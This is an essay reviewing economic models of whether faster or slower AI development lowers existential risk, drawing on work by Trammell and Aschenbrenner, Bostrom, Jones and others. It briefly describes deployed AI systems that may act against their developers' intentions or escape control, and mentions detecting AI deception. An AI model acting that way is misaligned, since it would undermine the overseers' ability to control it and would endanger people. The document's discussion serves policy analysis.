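If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability of a catastrophe that ends humanity is 18.1%. The probability is a little below 20% because such a catastrophe can happen only once. If the world gets through the stage in 50 years at the same annual rate, the cumulative hazard halves and the probability falls to 9.5%.

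### Less time at each dangerous level

That calculation describes the simpler of the two mechanisms behind the case for speed. Suppose the hazard rate, *δ*(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The cumulative hazard can then be summed over levels of technology instead of years. It is the integral of *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* over all the levels still to come, where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling that speed halves the time spent at each level, which halves the cumulative hazard.

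Faster progress lowers total risk only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, whether or not progress temporarily speeds up. So in this model acceleration either helps or makes no difference. Stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard then stays above zero for ever. At a constant 0.2% a year, the probability of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 350 years and 86% after a thousand.

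Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than today, but humanity would have to live through nuclear standoffs and risky biotechnology again. If such setbacks happened often enough, humanity would presumably fail to get through one of these periods without catastrophe.

Faster progress can lower total risk while raising it in the near term. Suppose technology must pass through two stages before the world becomes safe, the first with a hazard of 0.1% a year and the second with a hazard of 0.3%, and each lasts 50 years at the normal pace. Doubling the speed cuts the total risk from 18.1% to 9.5%. But it raises the risk over the next 50 years from 4.9% to 9.5%, because the world reaches the more dangerous stage sooner. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted that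 concern for the short term, rather than the long term, can justify slowing technology in this case. Longtermists, who usually argue for caution, would have to favour speed.

The gain in technology also has to last. If a boom ends in a bust, the world may spend some years at a more dangerous level of technology without getting through the earlier levels any sooner, and total risk can rise. In this model, unlike Ord's, progress can change whether a catastrophe happens, not only when.

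### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised risk throughout history, someone relying on the first mechanism alone would be accelerating on "blind hope". Their reason for expecting better is that as people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

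Risk may then rise and later fall, like pollution in a country that industrialises and cleans up once it can afford to. Economists call this hump-shaped pattern a Kuznets curve. In the 2024 model the hazard rate is

*δ* = *δ̄* *A*^*α* *x*^*β*

where *x* is the share of possible consumption that society actually enjoys, and *δ̄*, *α* and *β* are positive constants. Society gives up the rest by paying for things like pandemic detection, or by forgoing products that it has banned as too dangerous. If *x* stays the same, better technology raises the hazard. A poor society leaves *x* at 1 and accepts the danger. A rich one lowers *x*, and eventually lowers it fast enough to outweigh the new dangers.

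The planner who makes this choice need not be a longtermist. In the simulation, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, which would make Bostrom's astronomical numbers almost irrelevant. Expecting faster growth also leads people to take more precautions now, because a better future gives them more to lose from a catastrophe.

Whether humanity can survive in this model depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by a number called *γ*. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. A rich planner then loses little by giving up another 1% of consumption, and the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance of lasting survival. When *γ* is exactly 1, as economists often assume, every doubling improves life by the same amount. The hazard still falls, but so slowly that a catastrophe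 is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on their choice of 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics.

They also assume that the world can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety. In their formula, this means *β* is larger than *α*. If even that much spending couldn't keep up with new dangers, humanity could survive only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

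The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises until about 2050 and then declines, leaving humanity with roughly a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ahead by ten years would improve that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a worthwhile gain from a change that also makes people richer, but it is small for a decade of progress.

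Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their argument isn't a case against regulation, since faster growth helps in their model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. With the simulation's values, regulation eventually halves the share of possible consumption that people enjoy about every 58 years. Others have interpreted the paper more loosely. For example, *AI acceleration*, a *Faster, Please!* newsletter article about the 2024 version, ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

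### When haste makes the transition more dangerous

In the numerical example, faster progress can raise total risk if the dangerous stage ends with a risky invention. Suppose the invention has a 5% chance of destroying humanity if people take 100 years to reach it, and a 15% chance if they rush there in 50. The total risk is then 22.2% at the slow pace and 23.1% at the fast one, even though rushing halves the time at risk.

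Short timelines make the result much more lopsided. The table adds a case in which the invention is ten years away at the normal pace, with the same hazard of 0.2% a year until then:

| Years until the invention | Risk while waiting | Risk from the invention | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1% | 5% | 22.2% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 15% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 15% | 15.8% |

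If the invention is a century away, haste lowers total risk as long as it keeps the transition risk, originally 5%, below 14.0%. If the invention is ten years away, that limit falls to 5.9%, because haste avoids only five years of waiting, which carry about one percentage point of risk.

When AI is near, the main question is therefore whether rushing raises the transition risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the hazard rate depends on the speed of development raised to a power, *ζ*. If development goes twice as fast, the hazard rate is 2^*ζ* times as high, but the risky period lasts half as long. When *ζ* is 1, as in Charles Jones's models, the two effects cancel and speed doesn't change the transition risk. Faster development lowers the risk when *ζ* is below 1 and raises it when *ζ* is above 1.

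The December 2025 version gives the same condition, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and there may be a limit to how fast the world should go. But the safest growth rate is still above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

That is a weak requirement, as the case of *ζ* = 2 shows. Suppose again that the transition risk is 5% at the normal pace. If the invention is a century away at that pace, the safest course is to reach it in about 51 years, nearly twice as fast. If it is ten years away, the safest course is to take about 16 years. Progress continues in both cases, but the second is a substantial slowdown, so a supporter of slowing AI can accept everything in the quoted passage.

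*ζ* could easily be above 1 for AI development. Researchers who build one powerful system and study it before building the next may discover a fault they can avoid the second time, but they lose that chance if they build both at once. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI, though, and faster development might also prompt enough extra caution to compensate.

Faster progress can lower risk even when *ζ* is well above 1 if a planner responds well, tightening precautions as experiments become more frequent. The condition becomes *ζ* < 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), and the simulation's values put the upper limit on *ζ* at 5. This higher limit applies only after society has started to give up consumption for safety, which happens around 2050 in the simulation. Until then the limit is still 1, so AI that arrives within ten years would come too early for the higher limit to apply.

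The higher limit also assumes that one precaution can protect against several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens works equally well however many laboratories are active, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A good method for detecting deception could help every company, but each new system still needs its own tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their treatment of transition risk "in no sense a thorough study".

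### How much risk waiting adds

A delay adds little risk if state risk is low, but estimates of state risk differ greatly. The hazard of 0.1% a year in the 2024 simulation comes from a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. In the forum discussion of the first draft (leopold), Trammell used a much lower current hazard for illustration, 1% per century. He guessed that most of it came from things that already existed, such as nuclear stockpiles, and that stopping growth would reduce it only to about 0.8%. At 0.8% per century, a ten-year delay adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

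Another participant, Issa Rice, started from Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-made existential risk over the next hundred years. He removed the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and estimated a risk of 0.3% to 4% for a century without growth. Trammell replied that most of Ord's 19% comes from developments expected later in the century, so the present hazard is already far lower. That is a fair correction, but it also weakens the case for hurrying, because if the present is fairly safe and most of the danger lies in future inventions, taking a few more years to prepare would add little risk.

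Waiting is riskier if AI systems already in use are dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI itself. A system in use poses a state risk because it may act against its developers' intentions, and each further month gives it more chances to do so. Building a stronger system adds a transition risk, which depends on how much stronger the system is rather than on how quickly it was built. A pause stops the transition risk for a while but leaves the state risk in place. Someone who wants a pause should therefore prefer one before companies have deployed systems that could escape their control.

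### Safety that comes with time

The comparison so far leaves out the main purpose of a slowdown, which is to let safety catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe a case in which slower growth makes survival possible. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving.

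Yudkowsky's argument about serial research has the same structure. The case for speed assumes instead that technology and wealth bring protection, as with vaccines.

The same thing can happen with AI even if speed has no direct effect on transition risk. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard from building stronger AI is proportional to the speed of development, so *ζ* is 1. But accumulated safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies the whole hazard by e^(−*S*), and research adds to *S* every month. With the model's assumed values, a year of safety research at the normal share of computing power adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts every later hazard by nearly two thirds.

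For comparison, Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which rapid AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. An extra year of research at the rate just given, before that development begins, would lower the risk to about 39%, plus whatever risk existing systems posed during the year. The size of this reduction depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which Gan points out nobody has measured. If a year of research cut later hazards by only 1%, the same delay would lower the risk to about 74.7%, and a modest risk from existing systems would cancel the gain.

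### Curves that span centuries

Rice asked in 2019 why the graphs in Aschenbrenner's draft covered centuries, when people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100 years. Over the first century alone, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. Alex HT, who later wrote a summary of the paper, replied that other parameter values would shorten the curve to decades. But he agreed that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never arrive.

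The 2024 simulation has the same difficulty. Only about a fortieth of its remaining cumulative hazard falls in the next ten years, and after the peak the hazard declines slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years and gives it a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would put the risk for that decade at about nine times the simulation's figure.

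AI might compress the curve by accelerating growth. With the simulation's values, the hazard eventually falls at a fifth of technology's growth rate. If AI raised technology's growth to 30% a year, the hazard would halve about every 12 years. This would greatly benefit a world that had already survived the arrival of AI, but it would offer no protection during the arrival.

In the model with state risk alone, crossing a high peak quickly is better than crossing it slowly, so one commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* was wrong to think the argument "probably breaks down if the peak is high enough". But a high peak does make the benefit of an earlier start easy to lose. Suppose AI carries a 50% risk whenever it arrives, and the hazard until then is 0.1% a year. Arriving ten years sooner raises humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point, and that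 gain disappears if haste raises the risk from AI to 50.5%.

Aschenbrenner himself has short timelines. According to Faster, Please!, he argued in 2024 that human-level AI would probably emerge by the late 2020s, and warned that racing through the rapid improvement that might follow would create extreme risks. He recommended, among other things, better security at AI companies and a partnership between industry and government, so he evidently does not expect general growth alone to make AI safe.

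### Does consumption drive the risk?

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the present danger is temporary, according to *Summary*, a forum post on his paper. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model makes risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society that tires of buying more things may consume less of what is dangerous, but it has no similar reason to stop developing new technology.

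Alex HT explained the assumption by saying that knowing how to alter organisms harms nobody, while many laboratories producing strange organisms might. He acknowledged that AI could be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers Thorstad's objection, because in it technology directly raises the hazard and only giving up consumption lowers it. That answers the objection about what causes the risk, but the model still assumes that giving up consumption reliably reduces the risk. A rich country can close a dangerous laboratory, but it can't make people forget a published method for building a pathogen, and if someone has stolen a dangerous AI system, forgoing the profits from it won't bring it back.

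### A single planner and rival states

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, made the most damaging criticism, which another forum user quoted under Aschenbrenner's draft. The model treats the world's safety policy as a single decision by people weighing consumption against danger. Shulman thought this assumed away almost the whole problem. He argued that such a world would have no nuclear weapons and, after earlier coronavirus outbreaks such as SARS, would have spent enough on surveillance and protective equipment to stop Covid-19.

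Real decisions differ because the people who make them bear only a small part of the consequences. Even the largest countries contain a minority of the world's people, and politicians care more about their own terms of office than about distant disasters. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that fears conquest may build a dangerous technology however rich its citizens are, so wealth need not lead to caution. Shulman argued that a world that solved these coordination problems could have both very low risk and high consumption.

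Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. They say that acceleration may help less or even do harm if policy is far from optimal, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that it is. But they write that slower progress would lower total risk only if there were a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that growth would bring.

That test is hard to meet when the danger lasts for centuries, since governments have time to learn from their mistakes. It is much easier to meet if most of the danger comes with AI in the next ten years, because the failure then has to last only until AI arrives. An arms race between two companies or two countries could cause a failure that long.

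People would also have little time to get rich enough for their priorities to change. An extra percentage point of annual growth for ten years would make them about 10% richer. If *γ* is 1.5, giving up 1% of their consumption would then hurt them only about 5% less. A government could gain far more by doubling its safety spending, and it wouldn't need to wait for its citizens to get richer.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different conclusion from the same kind of economics. If societies care more about safety as they grow richer, safety deserves more weight relative to growth over time, other things being equal. If transformative AI could come soon, even a few years of progress on protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

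## The case for speed for the sake of people now alive

Delaying advanced AI would lead to deaths even in a world without nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could cure disease and reverse ageing, many people who die during a ten-year slowdown would have lived much longer without it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for their sake.

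Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist, so on his view nobody loses anything by never being born. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, sums up the general idea in the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The idea appeals partly because it seems to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

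Bostrom's results are about what would be best for people alive today, and he says openly that he leaves out future generations. When he counted them in 2003, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best timeline all things considered would require weighing other important factors, and that his planned analysis of existential risk "might never get done".

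Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics often make because, unlike someone who refuses to play roulette, a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease. The patient may still benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, and most of Bostrom's models are about how long to wait.

### Launching now or never

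In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never build it. Without it, they live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy of 73 and its median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when

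(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below about 97%.

That limit depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as it is now. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the model assumes that everyone gets the treatment immediately.

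He does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. The comparison with never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

### Choosing when to launch

The second model lets safety work reduce the risk while people wait. Let *p* be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 a year, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

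*r* *p* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

A pause benefits people now alive if it lowers the risk each year by more than their chance of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have gone well, minus a small credit for the time they live while they wait. If the risk is 20%, the pause must lower it by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. If the risk is 5%, the pause must lower it by more than about 2.3 points a year, nearly half of the total risk.

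From this condition Bostrom derives the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, for this model and three more elaborate ones. The second column, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now would still be better than never launching.

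| What the model assumes | Limit for now or never | Best delay if risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 44% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.8 years |
| Same, and life is twice as good after launch | 72% | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 13.2 years |
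| Same, and extra life has diminishing value | 61% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect on the now-or-never comparison. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and today's 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. The higher limit applies only to someone who cares about the year 3300 as much as about next year.

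A better life after the launch gives people more reason to launch early, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and the same safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk exceeds about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. This is because a better life afterwards also gives people more to lose if the launch kills them, so they still gain by waiting for the risk to fall.

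The last row takes into account that most people would refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining lifespan. Bostrom bases this level of caution, which is fairly mild, on studies of how people value length of life. Someone with 40 years left who doesn't discount future years would accept the coin flip if winning meant living another 102 years rather than 80. Anyone who would refuse that bet too should wait longer than the table suggests.

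An early launch can be best when safety progress is either slow or fast, and the longest waits come at rates in between. In the undiscounted model, if the risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it a year, it is best to launch at once because waiting reduces the risk so little. If safety work removes 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, by which time most of the risk has gone.

In the last version of the model, if the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would be worse because too many people now alive would die before the risk fell much further.

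### How much a short delay costs

Bostrom's models overstate how many people a short delay would kill. A constant death rate of 1/40 per year gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies that 2.5% of the population, or about 200 million people, die in the first year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die next year, because deaths are concentrated among the old.

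With the real death rate in the undiscounted model, the risk reduction needed to justify a pause at 20% risk falls from 1.9 to about 0.55 percentage points a year. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The best delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. At a starting risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best.

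The short delays also depend on the prospect of very long lives. If AI added only 20 years to life expectancy, people facing a 20% risk should again wait about 11 years, even with Bostrom's death rate. His argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the risk is already down to a few per cent, or that safety research will achieve very little. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and falling by a tenth each year can still want a long delay even if they care only about people now alive.

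### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety work to advance quickly once researchers can test the real system and perhaps use it in their research, then to slow as the easy problems run out.

In one of his examples, the AI becomes available after five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. For the next three and a half months, the rate rises to 70% a year, which removes about 30% of the remaining risk. Safety work removes another 25% over the following year, and then the rate returns to 5% a year. The best pause before deployment lasts about nine months if the initial risk was 20%, 1.3 years if it was 50%, and 2.2 years if it was 80%.

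Bostrom then supposes that people can speed up the first stage. If the AI could be available immediately, those facing a 20% risk should choose that, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. On the original schedule, they would launch almost six years from now at a risk of about 9%. Going faster brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the risk by one percentage point. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the AI exists and then be ready to slow down before deploying it at full scale.

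The advice to speed up matters most if AI is far away. In a similar example with AI twenty years off, people facing a 20% risk should bring the launch forward by nearly 19 years. If AI is about to arrive anyway, there is little left to speed up, and the useful part of the advice is to pause.

This plan also requires developers who rushed to build the AI to stop once they have it. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A company pausing alone could then have time for the first burst of safety progress but not for the year that follows. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, and Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire.

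In his last model, the risk is unknown. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals the risk of catastrophe at the time. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so one pass is little evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning. In the five-year example, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another example, the tests reassure people enough to shorten the pause by two years, and the average risk rises slightly. A rule for which test results justify a launch is better than a date fixed in advance, provided that developers follow it.

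### Wealth is a weaker reason than health

The gains Bostrom describes come mainly from longer lives, whereas economists usually describe the benefits of AI in terms of income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) compares the two and finds that higher incomes usually justify much less risk than longer lives do.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society decides how many years to use it, then switches it off and keeps the income it has reached. Another year is worth the risk as long as

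*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the annual risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year with AI then costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected lost life and raises consumption by 10%. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

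The stopping point depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where *γ* is 1, *v* rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If *γ* is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

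Whether society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction also depends on the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is worth 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. Society should then never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. Let *U*₀ be the value of the future without AI and *U*₁ its value if AI is adopted and goes well. Adopting it is worthwhile if (1 − *δ*)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

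*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

Suppose *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is 1. A year with consumption *c* is then worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones's planner gives each future year 2% less weight than the one before, half of it because 1% of people die each year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the future is worth

*U*₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

If AI raises growth to 10%, the last term becomes 1/(0.02 + 0.10) and the total rises to about 342. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise the total only to 350, because people who already have most of what makes life good can't gain much more from buying things.

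If AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. The planner's 2% falls to 1.5%, the total rises to about 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
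|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not much healthier therefore has little reason to accept a large risk unless *γ* is close to 1, so the case for speed depends mainly on medical advances.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations, and he finds that this does not always favour caution. When his planner discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations live longer too. But the planner must either adopt AI now or give up its benefits for ever. If a safer launch could bring the same long lives a decade later, future generations would lose very little from the delay and gain a better chance of existing.

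### Paying for safety and waiting for it

Jones's figures also give a rough estimate of how much people should pay to make AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, the assumption behind his $250,000 a year, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 per person. That is two and a half years' consumption for the average American. It overstates what people could bear to pay, because each dollar given up hurts more as income shrinks. But the amount is so large that spending much more on safety than we do now could be worthwhile even if the work were quite ineffective.

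Jones addressed this question in 2025, in the same work that produced the thousandfold shortfall mentioned earlier. For people now alive, spending on safety has an advantage over a pause because nobody has to die waiting for AI's benefits. They have reason to prefer spending wherever it would reduce the risk as much as a pause would.

In Jones's second model, a year's delay can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. Suppose *γ* is 2, AI halves the death rate, and adopting it now carries a 20% risk. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to below about 19.7%. Bostrom's undiscounted model requires a reduction more than six times as large, because life after the launch is so long in that model that a year of ordinary life hardly counts. In Jones's model, people who wait a year still enjoy most of what AI could give them.

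Bostrom cites an extension of Jones's work by Tom Houlden, who added pauses to the first model, in which each year of using AI carries a risk. Houlden also assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes people less willing to take risks for growth. In his example, AI raises growth to 30%, and a six-month pause lowers its annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost its value fairly slowly and either the discount rate was low or the cut in risk was the larger one. But it raised the value of the future by up to 3.3% when it was worthwhile, and lowered it by only about 0.4% when it wasn't.

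Houlden then calculated the best length of pause and at first found that most of his cases justified none. In August 2025 he reported that this calculation was wrong because his code had picked pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. A corrected version found worthwhile pauses, so the original table is poor evidence against pausing. None of these cases includes AI that reduces mortality, which would make delay more harmful and surviving the launch more valuable.

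### Children and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper because it considers only people alive today, though he names Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI. He accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life if it went well, but thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility by saying that he merely worked out what one view implies. Philosophers often do that, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also ends with practical advice, and a policymaker who remembers the surgery and harbour analogies may forget that the calculation left out future people.

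In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes a case that tests the choice in Bostrom's models to count only existing people. Suppose people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Parfit asks whether that would be bad. A view that counts only existing people gives no reason to regret it, since they all got the long lives they wanted. Anyone who thinks it would be very bad cares about more than the interests Bostrom's models include.

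Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against person-affecting views more directly. These views typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody has a duty to create extra people or to make their existence more likely. Using imaginary cases of fission, in which one person splits into two, Thornley argues that person-affecting views either have problems like those of the theories they are meant to improve on or turn out not to be very person-affecting. This is a reason to doubt the view as a complete theory of ethics, though someone could still give special weight to the interests of living people.

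Even a limited concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the undiscounted model, people who care only about themselves launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

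The models count children who are already alive, but the averages obscure how much their interests differ from those of older people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch. That person loses almost no life expectancy by waiting a year, so even a small reduction in risk justifies the delay. Someone with five years to live should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%, even if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

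Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He disagrees with the objection that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, while a ten-year-old has not. He thinks it mistakes the hardships of old age for a lack of value in extra years. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value being alive, but the researchers did not ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

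He does consider such family feeling, but expects it to roughly cancel out because young people also care about parents and grandparents who can't wait. Häggström replies that this covers only concern for the living, and that he also cares about people who will be born later. Who counts as living also depends on when the decision is made, so a child born in 2030 counts for nothing in a 2026 decision but as much as anyone in a 2031 decision.

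### Consent

Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the models assume. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. That is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill or if the treatment already existed. But Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would see a difference, which could lower the risk they are willing to accept.

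The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas launching a superintelligence risks the lives of people who have no way to refuse. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

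Supporters of speed can answer that a slowdown also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who will die before a cure arrives. This is a fair objection to treating delay as the neutral choice, but it does not justify letting a few developers decide for everyone. A worldwide vote would let the sick and the old argue for going faster.

### Better medicine without superintelligence

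Fewer people die during a delay if medicine improves in the meantime. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that treatments developed without superintelligence will, within five years, slow age-related decline by 90%. They might then do best to wait 50 years, until AI was very safe. At the lower death rate, about as many people would die in those 50 years as die in ten years now.

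If medicine only doubled the average remaining lifespan, from 40 to 80 years, the best delay in the undiscounted model would still rise from eight months to about six and a half years. This assumes a 20% risk and safety work that removes a tenth of it each year. Bostrom covers this possibility by rerunning his later models with a much lower death rate, but he does not estimate its likelihood, and his main results assume that it won't happen. He thinks large gains before superintelligence are unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

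If AI arrives within ten years, he is probably right that medicine will not have changed death rates much by then. But the same obstacles could slow the cures that superintelligence discovers. Less advanced AI might also speed up medical research without posing the same danger. If so, on the person-affecting view, it would be better to speed up those medical tools and take more time over superintelligence.

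## How soon transformative AI may come, and how far priorities depend on it

The arrival date of transformative AI affects both how many people would die during a delay and how much a growth reform could still achieve. As of the end of 2026, forecasters disagree about that date by decades.

### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland changed his by a similar amount. The group later improved its model and reported slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence in them.

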